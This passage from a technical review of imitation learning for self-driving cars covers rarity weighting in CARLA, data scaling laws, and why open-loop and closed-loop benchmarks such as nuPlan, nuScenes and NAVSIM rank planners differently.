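Setting off rises from 1% to 30% of the loss, and each such moment counts 68 times as much as a moment of steady driving. That ratio depends heavily on the bandwidth. At h = 0.5, the wide curves around the 800 steady moments overlap the setting-off action, and the ratio falls to about 2.6.

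Weighting also distorts the learned probabilities wherever the observation does not determine the right action. If the drawing did not show the traffic lights, a stopped car would look the same on red as on green. If the expert set off in 1 of every 100 such moments, plain cloning would learn to set off with a probability of 1%. The weights above would raise that to about 14%, and the car would often start on red. The drawing does show the lights, so the policy can distinguish the two cases.

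The average weight in this example is 1.43, which increases the whole loss and can act like a higher learning rate. Other methods, such as DenseWeight, which *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) describes, avoid this by rescaling the weights to average 1. Antonelo and colleagues' formula doesn't rescale them, so a small part of the improvement may have come from faster learning in general.

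### The CARLA driving score

The scores of 34 and 98 are CARLA driving scores, which multiply route completion by an infraction penalty, as on Bench2Drive. A higher penalty therefore gives a better score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists the factor by which each infraction multiplies the penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49.

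These are the average results that Antonelo and colleagues report, with the infraction penalty as a percentage:

| Driver | Town | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Red lights run per km | Traffic lights crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Town01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Expert | Town02 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Plain cloning | Town01 | 81 | 83 | 97 | 0.39 | 3.8 |
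| Plain cloning | Town02 | 34 | 53 | 66 | 3.08 | 2.8 |
| Weighted cloning | Town01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Weighted cloning | Town02 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 0 | 9.0 |

For plain cloning in Town02, multiplying average completion by average penalty gives 53% × 66%, or 35%, one point above the reported score of 34. The two figures generally differ because CARLA calculates a score for each route and then averages the scores. Suppose a car finishes one route but runs two red lights, scoring 49, and covers 20% of another without any infraction, scoring 20. The average score is 34.5, but average completion is 60% and the average penalty is 74.5%, which multiply to 44.7. The product is higher than the score because the car broke more rules on the route where it got further. In Town02 the two figures are almost equal, so any such link between completion and infractions was weak.

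In March 2025 CARLA replaced this formula, which multiplied a factor for each infraction, because a car could raise its score by stopping early, as Zimmerlin and colleagues showed on Town13. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the new penalty as 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ counts infractions of type j and cⱼ is 0.4 for a red light. Two red lights now give a penalty of 0.56, up from 0.49. If infractions occur at a steady rate and add k to the sum over a full route, the score after a fraction x of the route is 100x/(1 + kx), which always rises with distance. Antonelo and colleagues used the older formula, so their scores are not comparable with results under the new one.

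### What the gap between the towns measured

The expert's perfect score shows that the Town02 routes are drivable, but they are more demanding than the Town01 routes, crossing an average of 9.0 traffic lights instead of 4.7. A policy that is bad at traffic lights will do worse in Town02 even if it handles each light equally well in both towns.

By a rough calculation, the extra lights would explain about a third of the distance the plain policy lost. Suppose the policy has a fixed chance of stalling for good at each light, and the lights are evenly spaced. If it completes 83% of a route with five lights, that chance is 7.5%. It would then complete 72% of a route with nine lights, but it completed 53%. The extra lights can't explain why the policy ran about eight times as many red lights per kilometre, so its handling of each light must also have got worse.

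Weighted cloning removed nearly all of this loss with the same demonstrations, network and inputs, so the eight routes held enough information to drive in Town02. Plain cloning had failed to learn it, as was already visible in Town01, where the plain policy left 17% of the distance undriven. Most of the gap came from a failure to learn rare actions, which the new town made more apparent.

The score of 81 probably overstates how well the plain policy drives too, because the Town01 tests used all ten routes and the policy had trained on eight of them. A network that responds only weakly to traffic lights can still do well on routes it trained on. A separate score for the other two routes would have shown how much of the drop already occurred on unseen routes within Town01.

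The weighted policy's 98 is good evidence that it had not simply memorised Town01's streets, but much weaker evidence about new places in general, because the test left out most of what makes them difficult. CARLA draws the lane boundaries in both towns from its map, so they look the same, and only the road layout and the positions of the lights changed. A real car would have to build the drawing from its sensors, and it might make more mistakes in an unfamiliar city. In their earlier study, Couto and Antonelo had a network predict the drawing from three camera images. A policy cloned from the same ten routes, without weighting, then completed none of the six test routes in Town02, although there were no traffic lights to obey. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this failure to the predicted drawing alone.

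When Couto and Antonelo added pedestrians and other vehicles, which had been missing, their expert's driving score fell from 86 in Town01 to 46 in Town02. Their best policy, which practised in the simulator as well as copying the expert, fell from 82 to 45. The expert's drop shows that Town02 was much harder for both, so the policy's drop does not by itself indicate a failure of transfer.

Exact information about the surroundings doesn't guarantee good transfer either. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) tested the policy of that name, which receives exact object positions and a drawing of the road, on Town13's long routes. Its normalised driving score was 28.6 with Town13 in the training data and 13.4 without. Part of that drop may come from less varied data, since almost 40% of the original recordings were from Town13 and the researchers replaced them by repeating the others.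 Still, the drop was far larger than the two points the weighted policy lost on the short, empty routes of Town02.

### Weighting by rarity in other experiments

Wen and colleagues tried a similar idea on NoCrash's dense traffic, with camera images as input. Their unweighted policy, which received a short history of images, completed 33% of episodes. When they grouped the expert's actions and weighted each group by the inverse of its frequency, the success rate fell to 20%.

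Wen and colleagues' own method raised it to 43% by giving more weight to rare changes in action. To find these changes, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone and picked out the moments when it failed, such as when a light turned green or a car braked ahead. Steering through a long bend may be rare, but it is easy to predict after the first moment, so it gets little extra weight. But the method only matched a policy that saw a single image, which also completed 43%. When they made the weights too steep, the car sometimes could not keep to its lane because ordinary driving counted for too little.

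Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, had more success choosing training moments by rarity. The study trained planners on over 100,000 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars, using offline reinforcement learning, which adds a reward for good driving to what the recordings show. In closed-loop simulation on 1,000 other scenarios, choosing moments when the expert's action was rare cut red-light violations from 15% to 4% and collisions from 16% to 6.5%. When the moments were instead chosen because five simpler cloned policies disagreed on them, the rates were 2.5% and 5.5%.

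The gains were small on a large set of real driving logs. Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *RedLight-VLA* that cars were setting off from rest in about 2.8% of recorded moments and braking hard in about 1.5%. They capped the weights at 15 and rescaled them to average 1. In scenes with traffic lights, weighting alone reduced the average error in predicted position over three seconds from 0.274 to 0.264 metres. Combined with extra training in recognising lights and stop lines, it reduced the share of predictions that overshot the line on red from 7.3% to 6.8%, but wrong stops on green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. All of these tests were open-loop, so they could not detect whether a car would have stalled permanently.

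Antonelo and colleagues may have gained so much more because they had so little data. At 4.7 lights per route, their eight training routes crossed fewer than 40 traffic lights, and the expert did not have to stop at every one. A company with millions of recorded moments has thousands of green-light starts to learn from even without weighting.

### Widening the demonstrations

Reweighting demonstrations cannot add situations that the expert never recorded. Kieto (2026) worked on the problem of missing situations in three stages in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*. Kieto reports that about seven minutes of manual driving produced a policy that followed the road in Town01 and crashed in roughly one run in ten, but released no data from that stage. The next stage used several hours of more varied recordings.

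For the final stage, Kieto wrote a program that found the possible turns at the next junction from every starting point on the map. It placed the car up to 25 cm and 3 degrees off its normal position, then let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. The program kept a recording only if the car made one of these turns and more examples of that turn were still needed. This gave 448 recordings from Town01 and Town02, totaling about 3.3 hours.

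The resulting policy, which uses a camera, a laser scanner and a list of points along the lane ahead, drove by itself for hours without a collision, on training routes and others. It also drove in a CARLA town outside its training data, on a curved, multi-lane road unlike any in Town01 or Town02. Kieto watched these runs but did not score them, and reports them only as observations.

The study therefore gives no figure for the effect of coverage, and it changed the amount of data along with the variety. The policy also had help from the simulator's map, which supplied the points along the lane, and from markers for those points in the camera images. The autopilot ignored traffic lights, so the policy never had to learn the action at which plain cloning failed in Antonelo and colleagues' test.

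Balancing the turns didn't balance the training data, because a 30-second recording of a left turn consists mostly of driving up to the junction and away from it. As a result, 89% of the training examples still showed straight driving, and the policy's steering errors were larger on turns. Weighting and wider coverage could be useful together, but neither study combined them. Kieto has proposed a controlled test of the amount of data by training the same policy on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of the checked recordings and counting collisions and completed routes for each.

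## From 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations: what more data buys

Antonelo and colleagues' policies learned from about half an hour of simulated driving. Car makers can record far more, and they need to know how much each extra hour improves a policy. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured this with data from real roads in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The researchers, from the Chinese car maker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, collected about 4 million demonstrations in a variety of cities, totaling more than 30,000 hours and averaging roughly 27 seconds each.

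The researchers trained the same network on sets of 10,000, 50,000, 200,000, 700,000, 2 million and 4 million demonstrations, each time until it stopped improving. The network plans the next six seconds from seven cameras' images, laser scanner points, the route, the state of the traffic lights and the car's own motion. They tested each version open-loop on 1,300 recordings and closed-loop in 100 simulated scenes.

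### Open-loop error

The open-loop score is the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the positions the policy planned and those the human driver reached. Zheng and colleagues fitted this formula to it:

Y = 0.6833 · X^(−0.188)

Here X is the number of demonstrations and Y is the rescaled error, so only ratios of Y matter. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.188) = 0.88, a cut of 12%. Ten times the data cuts the error by 35%, and halving the error takes about 40 times the data. Each doubling gives the same percentage cut but takes more driving than the last. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations takes about 75 more hours, while going from 4 million to 8 million takes another 30,000 hours.

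A formula of this kind, called a power law, has no floor, so with enough data the error would approach zero. Zheng and colleagues fitted it to six points at most, too few to show whether that holds. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simpler camera-based policy at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and they found that adding a floor gave a better fit:

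y = 0.543 + 1.358 · x^(−0.396)

Here x is in hours and y is the position error at the end of a three-second plan, scaled so that the 16-hour policy scores about 1. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, close to the floor of 0.543. Doubling the data again would cut the error by less than 2%, compared with 12% under Zheng and colleagues' law. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would need about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. These figures may be too low, because an earlier fit to the smaller training sets predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192.

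How much data a policy needs depends partly on its network. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the image encoder with one about twice as large, the policy needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller version's result at 8,192 hours.

The largest study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. The researchers used 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, to predict the movements of eight road users at once. They scaled up the network and the data together and plotted training loss against total computation. A power law with a floor again fitted better than one without. They suspect the floor comes from the limited amount of data, overlapping training examples and simplified inputs, though it may also reflect how unpredictable road users are.

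Large networks can also stop improving because steering and speed targets give them too little to learn from. In *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model was trained only to copy the driver's path, and its average error fell only from 1.54 to 1.48 metres as the training data grew from 700,000 to 70 million camera frames. When the model also had to predict camera images, the error fell from 1.60 to 1.06 metres. Li and colleagues conclude that training on actions alone leads to early saturation, but their second model, built differently, improved from 1.42 to 1.11 metres without predicting images, so training on actions alone does not always cause an early plateau.

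### Closed-loop scores

For the closed-loop tests, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt recorded scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns photographs into a three-dimensional scene that a simulator can show from new positions. They scored each drive on safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The rule-following score rose overall but fluctuated. Zheng and colleagues point out that the training loss contains no traffic rules, so the policy has to infer them from examples and may mistake correlations for causes, a problem known as causal confusion.

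The contrast with the smooth open-loop curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Zheng and colleagues could reconstruct only some of their test scenes, and they acknowledge that the closed-loop and open-loop test sets are not aligned, so part of the difference may come from the scenes. Closed-loop gains would also slow somewhat even if they followed the open-loop law exactly, because each doubling of the data removes 12% of a smaller remaining error.

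Naumann and colleagues found a much clearer plateau. They tested their policies on two simulated highways with little traffic and measured the average distance driven before the car left the drivable area. This distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at around 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Enlarging the planning part of the network did not help. They attribute the plateau partly to state drift. The policies had also trained on real images but drove on simulated ones, and altering the training images to narrow that gap made no difference either.

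*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the image problem by giving its policies vehicle positions and a map. The behaviour-cloning policy stopped improving much in closed-loop simulation after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. A second policy, which learned by trial and error in the simulator, had far fewer collisions after training on at most 10,000 scenes. The recorded scenes were evidently varied enough to teach better driving than the cloned policy learned from them.

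To find out what the cloned policy had learned from the extra data, Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal signals where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the signals carried more information about the car's own plan and less about distant, irrelevant vehicles. But in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed random vehicles, which should have made driving easier. This suggests that the policies relied on other traffic in ways that had little to do with avoiding it.

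Two studies did not find a general plateau. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of planner in CARLA on five training sets, each about twice the size of the last. The first kind outputs a single best guess, and its success rate on Bench2Drive rose more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. The second, a diffusion planner, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one plausible plan. It did slightly worse than the first with little data, but its success rate kept rising at the same pace up to the largest set. Adding 8,000 routes to an existing training set raised the diffusion planner's success rate from 55% to 73%. As usual on Bench2Drive, the policies had trained in the test towns.

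Baniodeh and colleagues also found that closed-loop failures kept falling as training computation grew. They adapted their networks to plan only for the Waymo car along a given route, then tested them in 30-second simulations where some road users repeated their recorded movements and others reacted. They argue that open-loop and closed-loop results disagreed in earlier comparisons because those comparisons mixed different designs, whereas their own study varied only the scale.

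Their result contradicts the plateau in the other studies less directly than it seems to. The Waymo networks grew along with the data, so the study can't show what more data would do for a network of fixed size like Zheng and colleagues'. The networks received a processed description of the scene instead of camera images, so imperfect simulated views didn't affect them. A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. The last two conditions measure similarity to the recording, as open-loop tests do. A plateau in closed-loop driving is therefore common for cloned policies, but whether it appears depends on the type of planner, the size of the network and the test.

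### Adding rare scenarios

Adding more data of every kind brought diminishing closed-loop gains, so Zheng and colleagues changed the mix of data. They sorted the recordings into 23 scenario types and chose two that the policy handled badly. Judging by their labels, these were lane changes near a side road and merges from a side road onto a main highway. The researchers then increased the number of demonstrations of these two types while keeping the total at 2 million.

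| Scenario type | Demonstrations at first | After first increase | After second increase | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOWN_SUBROAD_LC | 4,972 | 7,218 | 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| SUBROAD_TO_MAINROAD_HIGHWAY | 643 | 1,485 | 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the targeted data, and report improvements of 9.7–16.9% and 22.8–32.9%. The first step actually added 45% to one type and 131% to the other, and the second brought the totals to about four times the original numbers. Based on the errors in the table, the smallest improvement at the second step should be 24.6%, not 22.8%.

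For the lane-change type, about 17,000 extra demonstrations cut the error by 33%. If that type followed the general law, the same cut would take eight times as much data across all types, or nearly 15 million extra demonstrations. The targeted recordings replaced less than 1% of the others, but Zheng and colleagues give no results for the other 21 types, so it isn't clear whether any of them got worse. The tests were open-loop, and 1,300 recordings spread evenly over 23 types would give fewer than 60 for each.

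Unlike the weighting that Antonelo and colleagues used, new recordings also add variety, such as different roads and traffic during the same manoeuvre.

Choosing two weak scenario types by hand does not tell a company how to divide a whole budget. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automated the choice. They divided their recordings into groups, for example by city, and ran small training experiments to estimate how much each group would improve the driving score. For group i, they modelled the gain from adding n clips as

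aᵢ · (1 − e^(−n/τᵢ))

where aᵢ is the most that the group can add to the score and τᵢ controls how quickly its value runs out. The method then adds one clip at a time, always from the group with the largest expected gain.

Suppose group A could add 4 points with τ = 500, and group B could add 2 points with τ = 100. The first clip from B adds about 2/100 = 0.02 points and the first from A about 4/500 = 0.008, so the method starts with B, although A could add more in total. After about 92 clips from B, the next one would add no more than the first from A, and the method begins to draw from both.

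Dimlioglu and colleagues matched the score of a policy trained on all the data while using 42% fewer clips. They tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real recordings to check planned paths for collisions, progress and rule-following. They did not hold out any of the four cities in the data (Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore), so their result covers training efficiency in known cities but not transfer to a new one.

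Extra data with the wrong mix can even make a model worse. Li and colleagues first trained models on a large set of ordinary driving and then on the harder manoeuvres in NAVSIM. Models that learned only from actions often did worse than if they had trained on NAVSIM alone, while those that also predicted images did better.

### New combinations and new places

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a policy could handle types of situation missing from its training data. They withheld two of the 23 scenario types, HIGHWAY_NUDGE_OBS (steering around an obstacle at highway speed) and WAIT_TURN (waiting in a queue to turn). They trained policies on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations of the other 21 types, and kept only test recordings that fit none of those 21.

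The policy trained on 50,000 demonstrations had larger open-loop errors on scenario types withheld from training than on similar types it had trained on. The gap shrank quickly with more data. With 2 million demonstrations, the policy's error on the highway obstacles was lower than on the familiar scenarios chosen for comparison. Zheng and colleagues call this combinatorial generalisation. In their view, the policy had learned to drive fast and to steer around obstacles at low speed, and could now steer around them at high speed. It had similarly combined turning with queuing at red lights.

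Scenarios differ in difficulty, which weakens the comparison. A low error on highway obstacles may only mean that those recordings were easy to predict. A fairer test would compare the policy, on the same recordings, with one trained on the withheld types. The researchers trained such a policy on 2 million demonstrations, but they show only a few example paths, on which the two policies perform similarly. They also ran the test open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would have got past the obstacle safely.

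The experiment also doesn't show transfer to new places. The researchers withheld types of situation, not locations, and they don't describe a split that keeps training and test locations separate. The policy may have trained on the same highway when there was no obstacle on it. The result is evidence that a policy can combine familiar skills in familiar surroundings. That ability is useful in a new city, but it doesn't prepare the policy for unfamiliar signs, road layouts or rules.

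Naumann and colleagues separated their data by location. They linked any two recorded drives that passed through the same cell of a global grid, then assigned each group of linked drives entirely to training, validation or testing. The open-loop gains up to 8,192 hours were therefore measured on roads the policy had never trained on. But they deliberately kept the mix of road types, lighting and speeds similar across the split, and they had no native reference (a policy trained on the test roads) to show how much worse the policy drove on unfamiliar roads. They measured driving on new roads of a familiar kind, which is easier than driving in a new city with different streets and driving habits.

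Collecting demonstrations in every new city is expensive, so Baniodeh and colleagues examined a cheaper source, the other vehicles that a car's sensors record as it drives. They trained networks to predict only those vehicles, then tested them on the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations. They suggest that such recordings could help policies work in new areas, but they did not test this, and all their recordings came from Waymo's own cars.

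## When two tests rank planners in opposite order: the nuPlan comparison

Several of the scaling studies found that open-loop error kept falling with more data after closed-loop driving had stopped improving. Open-loop and closed-loop results differ more sharply for planners tested on nuPlan, a public driving dataset with its own simulator. A planner here is any policy, learned or hand-written, that outputs a path for the next few seconds. Most planners that score well open-loop drive badly in simulation, and the planners that drive best score poorly open-loop.

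### nuPlan and its closed-loop score

nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*, contains 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Driving differs between the four cities: people double-park in Boston, crowd around casino entrances in Las Vegas and keep left in Singapore. The drivers followed known routes, such as those between Las Vegas hotels. The researchers left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made their automatic labels less accurate.

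The simulator starts from a recorded moment and runs for 15 seconds. The planner produces a new path ten times a second, and a controller turns each path into motion that a real car could make. The planner receives the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map, so errors in reading camera images don't affect the results.

The closed-loop score begins with four conditions, each of which can multiply the result by zero. They are causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. Milder collisions and short spells in the wrong direction halve the score instead. The simulator multiplies these factors together and then multiplies the result by a weighted average of four other measures:

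score = (product of the four factors) × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

Here T is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision, P measures progress along the route, S measures compliance with the speed limit and C measures comfort. A car that drives safely and legally, covers 80% of the expected distance and brakes too sharply for comfort scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16 = 0.81. The same car would score zero if it drove into another car. The final score is the average over all scenarios, and most researchers multiply it by 100.

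The simulator can move the other road users in two ways. In non-reactive simulation, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In reactive simulation, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for keeping a distance from the car in front:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

The car's speed is v, its target speed is v₀, the gap to the car ahead is s, the safety margin is s\*, and the highest acceleration allowed is a. With the exponent δ set to 4, a car at half its target speed with a gap of twice the margin accelerates at 69% of the limit. At the same speed, it brakes gently if the gap shrinks to the margin. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both kinds of simulation, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered them too hard to model.

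### The reversal

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested seven planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planner's path for the next eight seconds with the path the human drove, and drops to zero if the two are too far apart. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, reactive | Closed-loop, non-reactive |
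|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned correction | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Human's recorded path | Replay | 100 | 80 | 94 |

Excluding PDM-Hybrid, the three planners with open-loop scores above 80 scored between 50 and 55 in reactive simulation, and the three with open-loop scores below 65 scored between 72 and 92. A poster on the same work, *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, gives slightly different figures (76 and 44 for Urban Driver, 44 and 92 for PDM-Closed) but shows the same reversal.

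PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centreline of the route for the next 120 metres and the car's own motion over the past two seconds. It has no information about other road users, yet its open-loop score is the best of the seven planners.

PDM-Closed has no learned parts. It considers 15 paths, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and assumes that other road users will continue at constant speed. It simulates each path for four seconds, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. If that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

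### Why the order reverses

The open-loop score penalises any choice that differs from the human's, even a good one. In one scenario that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, the IDM planner took a different lane from the human driver. It scored well closed-loop because it stayed on the road, but badly open-loop because its lane didn't match the human's. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated until it left the road. An open-loop test cannot reproduce this effect, called state drift.

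The two scores also depend on different parts of the planned path. The open-loop score covers all eight seconds, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two because the planner soon replaces the path with a new one. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid to exploit this difference. It uses a small network to correct PDM-Closed's path only beyond two seconds, which doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When the network corrected the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the reactive closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

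Past motion can improve a planner's open-loop score while making its driving worse. A version of PDM-Open without the centreline scored 69 open-loop and 51 closed-loop in reactive simulation when it received only the car's current state. Adding the car's motion over the past two seconds raised the open-loop score to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score to 38, which fits the copycat problem. With the centreline included, the history made almost no difference to either score.

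PDM-Closed's score of 92 may overstate how well it drives, because the way it chooses a path closely resembles the scoring formula. Karnchanachari and colleagues also warn that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in traffic that follows the same model. Such an advantage doesn't explain PDM-Closed's lead, since PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners on rare scenarios such as parked cars blocking the lane, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, though it was still the best overall, and PDM-Open's fell from 54 to 25. PDM-Open got past a parked car in one scenario, but only because it had failed to follow a bend in the centreline.

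### The ego-motion shortcut on nuScenes

The mismatch is more extreme on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore that was long the usual open-loop test for camera-based planners. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed, acceleration and turn command, with no camera or laser scanner data. They call the model an impractical toy, but its average position error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. Its collision rate was slightly higher (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

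The turn command also revealed part of the answer, because the researchers followed the usual practice of setting it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path from the inputs and still got an average error of 0.35 metres. They found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the human did. When they gave VAD blank images, its object detection collapsed but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its paths became absurd.

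Li and colleagues then counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. Paths from the network without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD, a camera-based planner with a larger position error. The cameras were useful, but the usual measures had not shown it.

### NAVSIM: four seconds without feedback

NAVSIM (*NAVSIM*, 2024), the benchmark that Dimlioglu and colleagues used to test their data selection, evaluates planners on recorded drives. The planner receives real camera and lidar data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along this path in a top-down drawing of the scene, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Because the planner gets no new images during those four seconds, the simulator doesn't have to generate any.

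The result is the PDM Score, or PDMS, which the researchers adapted from nuPlan's closed-loop score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover, TTC is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable path that covers 80% of the reference distance scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92, or 92 out of 100, however far it is from the human's path. Neither this formula nor nuPlan's accounts for red lights or stop signs.

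To remove easy scenes, the researchers discarded every moment at which holding speed and direction scored above 80. They also dropped moments at which the human driver's path scored below 80, since labelling errors most likely caused those low scores. Holding speed and direction scored 79 on the full data but scores about 21 on the filtered test set. A network that receives only the car's motion and a turn command scores 65.6, so it no longer matches the camera-based and laser-based planners in the original comparison, which score 83 to 84. The human drivers score 94.8.

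The best camera-based planner, DrivoR, has nearly closed that gap. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that it reached a PDMS of 94.6 after training with 134,000 extra samples. This doesn't mean it drives as well as a human, because each four-second plan starts from the human's own position, so the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes.

The NAVSIM paper compared its score, PDMS, with results from nuPlan's closed-loop simulator for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. PDMS agreed with the closed-loop results better than the open-loop score did for every type of planner. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with driving scores on Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark, for eight methods. The two rankings were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order), though some methods swapped places. The progress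 part of PDMS had a correlation of 0.83 with the CARLA score, compared with 0.45 for the collision part. Overcautious planners did well on NAVSIM but lost points in CARLA for driving slowly or running out of time.

### Pseudo-simulation

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) adds a test of recovery without running a full simulator. As in NAVSIM, the planner first plans four seconds from a real recorded view, and the simulated result gets a score, s₁. It then plans again from synthetic views, made in advance with 3D Gaussian splatting, of places near where the human driver ended up. These views differ in position, heading and speed, and are up to two metres to either side of the human's position.

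The simulator scores each synthetic view separately, as s₂ᵢ, and gives the most weight to the views closest to where the planner's own first path ended:

final score = s₁ · Σᵢ ŵᵢ · s₂ᵢ, with ŵᵢ proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance from view i to the end of the first path, the weights ŵᵢ add up to 1, and σ² is 0.1. Suppose a scene has two synthetic views, 0.1 and 0.4 metres from that point, which gives them weights of 0.68 and 0.32. If the planner scores 0.9 from the nearer view and 0.3 from the other, the weighted average is 0.71. If its first score was 0.9, its final score is 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. So a planner that drifts to one side is tested mainly on what it does next from that side.

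Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners in nuPlan with both pseudo-simulation and eight-second closed-loop runs. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.89, against 0.83 for a single test from the recorded view. Pseudo-simulation needed 13 plans per scenario on average, compared with 80 for the closed-loop runs. The nuPlan simulator has no camera images, so the planners received exact positions, and the correlation is not evidence about the quality of the synthetic views.

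To check the synthetic images, Cao and colleagues tested a camera-based planner trained only on real ones. It scored 62.3 from the real starting views and 61.0 from synthetic copies of them, so the rendering had little effect on the score. It scored 44.2 from the displaced views. They attribute most of that drop to the planner's difficulty with unfamiliar positions, although some displaced views may show harder moments.

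Cao and colleagues built NAVSIM's second version on pseudo-simulation. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led its leaderboard with 56.6, followed by a version of DrivoR with 54.5. A network using only the car's own motion scored 14.1. Scores are lower than in the first version partly because the scenes are harder and the formula is stricter and counts red lights. Cao and colleagues do not claim that pseudo-simulation predicts performance on real roads.

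### Replacing the rule-based traffic

All of these correlations treat nuPlan's closed-loop score as the standard, but that score is also flawed. Dauner and colleagues had already noted that replayed traffic is too aggressive, since it ignores the tested car, and that IDM traffic is too passive. An IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it doesn't make room for a merging car and may brake violently once that car has merged.

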